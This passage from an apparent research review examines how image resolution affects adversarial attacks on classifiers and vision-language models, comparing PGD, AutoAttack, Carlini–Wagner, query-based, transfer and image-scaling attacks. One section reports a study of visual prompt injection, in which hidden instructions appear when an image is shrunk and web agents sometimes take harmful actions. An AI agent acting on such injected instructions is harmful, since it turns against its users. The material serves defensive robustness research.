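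These reversals don't show that the larger images are inherently harder to attack, because the paper doesn't describe any attack that took the defence into account. The June 2026 study gives some reason for caution, since JPEG compression didn't reverse the trend there, and on Food-30 it lowered ResNet-50's MSE₉₀ at 400 pixels from 1.72 to 1.21 millionths.

### Vision-language models

*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest test on vision-language models. The researchers connected several image encoders to the same language model, Vicuna 7B. Two encoders, CLIP and a similar one called SigLIP, came in versions for small and large images. The researchers used white-box ℓ∞ attacks on 1,000 examples from each of six captioning and question-answering tasks.

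The table gives results for Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. The answer scores are percentages.

| Encoder and input size | Captions, no attack | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Answers, no attack | Answers, 4/255 | Answers, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
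| CLIP, 224 pixels | 116.4 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 73.9 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 119.0 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 70.0 | 28.8 | 26.7 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 118.7 | 59.7 | 7.3 | 74.5 | 41.9 | 30.4 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 124.1 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 31.2 |

At 4/255, the smaller version scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons across the six tasks. The difference can be large. Under attack, captions from the 224-pixel CLIP model kept about three quarters of their original score, while captions from the 336-pixel model kept about a quarter. This agrees with the pixel-count argument, since the larger CLIP input has 2.25 times as many values.

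At 8/255, the larger, 336-pixel version of CLIP did better on five of the six tasks, but this may be because the attack missed stronger perturbations. In one captioning test with ordinary PGD, the 336-pixel model scored 18.5 at 4/255 and 22.8 at 8/255. Every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so a thorough search at 8/255 would have lowered the score to 18.5 or below. The results at 4/255 may have the same problem, since Auto-PGD lowered the model's score only to 30.2 in that test, while ordinary PGD lowered it to 18.5.

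No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison on newer vision-language models. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a CLIP model on images of 112, 224 and then 336 pixels. The finished model classified 60.0% of ImageNet test images correctly under attack at 4/255, while an ordinary 336-pixel CLIP model classified none correctly. But they report robustness only for the final size and doubled the training budget in the last stage, so the effect of resolution remains unknown. *REVAL* (2025) states that vision-language models are less sensitive to perturbations when the original image has higher resolution, but this refers to ordinary image corruption, not adversarial attacks.

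## Why families of attack respond differently to resolution

An attack can fail because its budget is too small, because the search stops too early, because a perturbation computed on one network doesn't work on another, or because a detector catches it. Changing the resolution can make one of these failures less likely and another more likely. Even on the same images, one attack can therefore succeed more often at low resolution and another at high resolution.

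### Using the whole budget or stopping at the boundary

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD normally keeps raising the loss after the network misclassifies the image, so it changes many pixels more than necessary. *GreedyPixel* found that 70.4% of the changes AutoAttack made to 1,000 images were at the full limit of ±ε. Minimum-distortion attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner try to stop just past the decision boundary. This difference matters little if the attacker only has to fool a classifier, but it matters a lot if a detector also checks the images for signs of an attack.

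In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz and colleagues (2021) tested attacks against both. They gave networks of one design ordinary training on ImageNet photographs and on celebrity portraits, at 32, 64 and 128 pixels per side. The task for the portraits was to identify hair colour. Their detector breaks each image into light-and-dark waves, measures the strength of each wave, and uses a classifier trained on attacked and unattacked images to tell them apart. An attack succeeded only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector:

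success after detection = attack success rate × share of attacked images the detector missed

The table gives this rate as a percentage. PGD and AutoAttack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Photographs, 32 | Photographs, 64 | Photographs, 128 | Portraits, 32 | Portraits, 64 | Portraits, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 27.9 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| AutoAttack | 11.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 21.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
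| DeepFool | 53.0 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 46.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48.3 | 46.0 | 41.3 | 52.3 | 47.3 | 49.0 |

FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM) also did worse on large images. Between 32 and 128 pixels, BIM fell from 12.7% to 1.3% on the photographs and from 20.1% to 0.3% on the portraits.

The decline in these figures at higher resolutions came entirely from the detector, so it doesn't show that the network itself became harder for fixed-budget attacks to fool. PGD fooled the network on every photograph at all three sizes, and on the portraits its success before detection rose from 90.9% at 32 pixels to almost 100% at the larger sizes. The results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner were steady, but the detector missed about half of their images at every size. Guessing would do roughly as well, so the detector offered almost no protection against these attacks at any resolution.

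The size of the perturbations suggests why. If a detector were given the exact pattern to find in random noise, its accuracy would depend on the pattern's ℓ2 size relative to the noise. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 1.7 at 32×32 pixels, 3.5 at 64×64 and 7.0 at 128×128. The ℓ2 size needed to fool a network may grow much more slowly, as it did for the ordinary ResNet-50 on Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' food photographs. A fixed-budget attack therefore leaves increasingly more evidence than necessary as images grow, while a minimum-distortion attack doesn't. This explanation is only rough, because real detectors aren't given the pattern and real images aren't random noise.

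It does predict that fixed-budget attacks will escape more often with a smaller budget, and Lorenz and colleagues' further tests of AutoAttack support that. These are the results for portraits, in percentages.

| ℓ∞ budget | Fooled the network, 32 | Fooled the network, 64 | Fooled the network, 128 | Also escaped, 32 | Also escaped, 64 | Also escaped, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.0 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 33.3 |
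| 1/255 | 27.7 | 69.9 | 98.0 | 15.4 | 34.3 | 53.3 |
| 2/255 | 68.3 | 99.3 | 100 | 34.6 | 45.7 | 53.7 |
| 4/255 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 21.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The paper's table of budgets lists the 23.0% and 0.0% the other way round, but its main table gives 0.0% for 8/255, so the swap is probably a mistake.

At the three smallest budgets, larger portraits were easier targets even after detection. The detector partly reversed this order at 4/255 and fully reversed it only at 8/255. An attacker who chose the best of these budgets for each size would succeed on 37.5% of portraits at 32 pixels, 45.7% at 64 and 53.7% at 128. For the photographs, the rates would be 48.8%, 54.6% and 47.3%, with no clear trend. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack becomes less effective as resolution rises, but this applies mainly to an attacker who uses a larger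 budget than necessary.

The success rates before detection may include portraits that the network misclassified without an attack. The networks were about 91% accurate, so these errors could add about nine percentage points. That is far too few to explain the rise from 27.7% to 98.0% at 1/255.

People may respond to image size in the opposite way from this detector. *GreedyPixel* reports a test in which 30 participants looked for signs of an attack and judged 32 of 50 AutoAttack images from CIFAR-10 and 38 of 50 from ImageNet indistinguishable from the originals, at the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The difference is small and the two datasets contain different pictures, but it suggests that a perturbation can become easier for software to detect without becoming easier for people to see.

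Carlini–Wagner was also the exception in Sun and colleagues' 2019 experiments, where it was the only attack for which the smallest images weren't unusually easy targets. On Massoli and colleagues' blurred faces, however, its success depended strongly on resolution because it was limited to ten iterations. A minimum-distortion attack has no fixed limit on distortion, but a limit on iterations can stop it before it succeeds.

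### When the search runs out of queries

A query-based attack is often limited more by the number of queries the attacker can make than by the size of the perturbation. *GreedyPixel* illustrates this with an attack that works on one pixel at a time. The attack tries raising or lowering each of the pixel's three colour values by ε, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and testing each one takes a query. It keeps the best combination if that reduces the margin, then moves to the next pixel. It uses a substitute network, to which the attacker has full access, to choose which pixels to try first.

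One pass over the image therefore takes

height × width × 8 queries

so the cost grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The table shows what this meant at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column divides the average number of queries by eight.

| Images | Queries for one pass | Success with up to 20,000 queries | Success at the highest limit tested | Average number of pixels tried at that limit |
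|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 8,192 | 100% | 100% (20,000 queries) | 250 of 1,024 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 32,768 | 98.8% | 100% (100,000 queries) | 407 of 4,096 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 401,408 | 60.0% | 99.9% (400,000 queries) | 2,875 of 50,176 |

With 20,000 queries, the attacker can try 2,500 pixels. That is enough to cover a 32 × 32 image more than twice, but only 5% of a 224 × 224 image. The larger images look much harder to attack under this limit, but the difference almost disappears when the limit rises to 400,000 queries.

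A further experiment changed only the order in which the attack tried the pixels, keeping the images, target network, budget and query limit fixed. With 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of the 224 × 224 photographs when the order was random, 60.0% when it came from the best substitute network and 86.1% when it came from the target network's gradient. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image regardless of the order. The low success rate on large images therefore depended heavily on how well the attacker searched. Small images were easier because the search was shorter, whether or not their features were weaker.

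The same results suggest that larger images were easier targets when measured by the share of pixels the attack had to try, which was 24% at 32 × 32, 10% at 64 × 64 and 6% at 224 × 224. Since no value changed by more than 4/255, the average squared change needed was probably lower on the larger images too. This agrees with the pixel-count argument, although the attack had to try more pixels in total on larger images.

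High resolution also hinders the attacker less if each pixel can change by any amount. Without the ℓ∞ limit, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of photographs against an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an average of 980 queries, and on all the CIFAR-10 images with an average of 318. BruSLe, an earlier sparse attack, succeeded on 98.7% of CIFAR-10 images by changing 10 pixels (about 1%) and on 98.0% of the ImageNet photographs by changing 50 (about 0.1%). Which size looks easier for a sparse attack thus depends on whether the experimenter limits the number of changed pixels or their share.

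These comparisons don't isolate the effect of resolution, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, ImageNet has a thousand, and the target networks differ. The two ImageNet sizes make a closer comparison, but the 64 × 64 images are described as crops, so they may show less of the object. Lost detail could also shorten a search by bringing an image closer to the decision boundary, but *GreedyPixel* doesn't measure this effect separately from that of the number of pixels.

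### Black-box attacks on resized photographs

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, found the opposite trend for query-based attacks, which succeeded less often on smaller images, as did transfer attacks. The benchmark includes 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks. To test the effect of input size, Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet photographs to seven sizes, from 32 to 400 pixels per side, and gave them to pretrained networks without the usual preprocessing. The attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

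This result is compatible with *GreedyPixel* if the attacks in the two experiments were limited by different things. Many of the query-based attacks in the benchmark don't try every pixel separately. Square Attack changes whole patches, some others search among coarse patterns, and several use a substitute network to estimate the gradient. The number of queries they need therefore doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of pixels. If such an attack finds a good direction within its 10,000 queries, it is more likely to be limited by the ℓ∞ budget, and a larger input lets the attacker make more changes of the same size.

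Zheng and colleagues explain the trend geometrically. An attacker who can move in only two dimensions may have to go further to reach a decision boundary than one who can move in three. Suppose three values start at 0 and the network changes its answer when their sum reaches 1. An attacker who controls all three can raise each by 1/3, but one who controls only two must raise each by 1/2, so the ℓ∞ size of the smallest successful change rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

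This describes an attacker who loses control of part of an unchanged input, as in the experiments that allowed only coarse perturbations. It fits resized photographs less well. When a photograph is shrunk from 224 × 224 to 64 × 64, the network's filters cover a larger part of the scene and compute different features, so shrinking it isn't equivalent to locking some of its values. Zheng and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They plotted the surroundings of images at 64 and 224 pixels and found that the distance to the boundary, measured along the direction of the perturbation, was longer at 64. This supports their description of the result, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of pixels from the effects of everything else that changed.

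Falling clean accuracy complicates the comparison, as Zheng and colleagues recognise. For query-based attacks, they count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. For transfer attacks, they use

improvement = error rate under attack − error rate without attack

This correction stops ordinary mistakes from counting as successes, but it also limits the improvement to the network's clean accuracy. If images that the network already misclassified stay wrong under attack, the formula equals clean accuracy multiplied by the attack success rate. Suppose a network classifies 80% of large images and 20% of small ones correctly, and an attack fools it on half of the correct images at each size. The improvement is 40 points for the large images and 10 for the small ones, although the attack is equally effective on both. The correction could therefore explain part of the trend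 for transfer attacks.

The query-based results don't have this problem, but the selection effect still applies to them. It may be severe here, because the networks were pretrained rather than trained for each image size, and Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary took more queries to attack.

Transfer attacks are also limited by how similarly the substitute and target networks respond to a perturbation. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks generally transferred well between networks with the same kind of training, and poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained ones. They link this to the frequencies each network uses. Ordinary networks largely ignored certain frequencies, including the very lowest, while adversarially trained networks concentrated on them. Shrinking an image removes high frequencies, so it could change how well an attack transfers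 even if the classes stayed equally well separated. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary resolution, so their tests don't show whether this happens.

Their transfer results also apply only if the perturbation isn't resized before it reaches the target. They deliberately left out resizing, which a deployed system would often perform, because it could affect the comparison. In practice, resizing might remove part of the perturbation.

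Liang and colleagues reported higher transfer success for photographs with small or smooth objects, which doesn't conflict with these findings. They compared photographs with different content, while Zheng and colleagues resized the same photographs. Less detail in the main object can make an image easier to attack, even though having fewer pixels to change can make the attacker's task harder.

### Images that change when they shrink

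Image-scaling attacks succeed because the reduced copy differs from the original, and some newer attacks work in a similar way. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution Attack*, define success for an image x by two conditions. If x↓ is the reduced copy and f is the classifier, then

f(x) = the class shown at high resolution

f(x↓) = a different class shown at low resolution

Their example is a picture that looks like a guitar at full size and a dog when reduced. In a stricter version, the reduced copy has to resemble a particular photograph. They report high success rates against five standard ImageNet classifiers with inputs between 224 and 384 pixels per side.

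Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that current classifiers are vulnerable to changes in resolution. But they also require the reduced copy to look like the second class to a person, so a classifier that assigns it to that class has labeled it reasonably well. The attack also has no perturbation budget in the usual sense, because the attacker creates a new picture instead of slightly changing an existing one.

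*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* measures how far an image has to shrink for a similar effect. The researchers tested 300 images containing hidden instructions on four commercial vision-language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. An attack succeeded if the model reported the instruction when shown the reduced copy but not when shown the 512 × 512 image. The images, instructions and questions stayed the same at every size.

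| Reduced size | Original pixels for each remaining pixel | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 16 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 5.2 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 2.3 | 5.60% |

The models differed widely at 128 pixels, from 7.0% for Gemini to 30.7% for Claude, but none exceeded 10.7% at 224 or 336. The researchers designed the images to be reduced to 64 pixels, so the steep fall between 64 and 128 may partly reflect that choice. An attacker who prepared images for 128 pixels might do better there. The researchers describe 64 pixels as a stress test, not as the size that deployed models use.

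Reading the instruction seldom led to harmful behaviour. When the researchers placed the images on web pages visited by AI agents, Gemini noticed the instruction in 67.7% of cases, up from a baseline of 37.3%, and GPT-4o in 30.3%, up from 12.7%. Relevant harmful actions rose only from 2.3% to 4.0% of cases for Gemini and from 1.7% to 3.7% for GPT-4o.

These attacks depend on the difference between the original image and its reduced copy, so a small image that nobody shrinks can't be attacked this way. As with image-scaling attacks, weak features can't explain why they work, because the attack would fail if the reduced copy were too blurred to recognise or the model too poor at reading small images. The experiments also don't compare how easily an attacker can alter ordinary images at different resolutions.

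The defences that worked also suggest that the hidden instructions work by a different mechanism from pixel-level attacks. JPEG compression, which undid most Carlini–Wagner attacks in Mustafa and colleagues' experiments, did not help against the hidden instructions. They succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 69% with JPEG compression and resampling, and 67% with smoothing. A check that compared what a model read at several image sizes worked much better. On a separate set of 70 attacked images, it reduced success from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 clean images. After the researchers adapted the attack to the check, the check still reduced success from 42.5% to 15.0% on a further 40 images.

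### Comparing the families

The table separates cases where the same attack faced different limits. "Larger" and "smaller" refer to input size, while "more detail" and "less detail" refer to faces enlarged to a fixed input size.

| Family of attack | What limits the attacker | Easier targets | Are weak features needed to explain this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ℓ∞ budget: FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | The largest change to each value | Usually larger images | No. The attacker can change more values. |
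| The same attacks at 8/255, with a detector | Escaping detection | Smaller images | No. Larger images give the detector more evidence. |
| Minimum distortion, with networks retrained at each size | The distance to the decision boundary | Larger images by MSE, but often smaller ones by ℓ2 | No. Extra pixels and the choice of measure can explain much of it. |
| JSMA, Carlini–Wagner and EAD on faces, with limited search | The number of iterations or changed values | Usually faces with less detail | Possibly. Greater sensitivity to changes is another explanation. |
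| Targeted embedding attack on the base face network | Reaching one particular person's template | Faces with more detail | No. Weak features may hinder the attack. |
| Pixel-by-pixel queries | The number of queries | Smaller images, until the query limit is high enough | No. The search is shorter. |
| Query-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* | The number of queries and the largest change to each value | Larger images | No. Larger inputs allow more changes, and selection may add to the trend. |
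| Transfer attacks in *BlackboxBench* | The budget and the similarity between networks | Larger images | No. The correction for clean accuracy may also exaggerate the trend. |
| Attacks that exploit shrinking | How far the system reduces the image | Images that shrink the most | No. The model must recognise what the reduced copy shows. |
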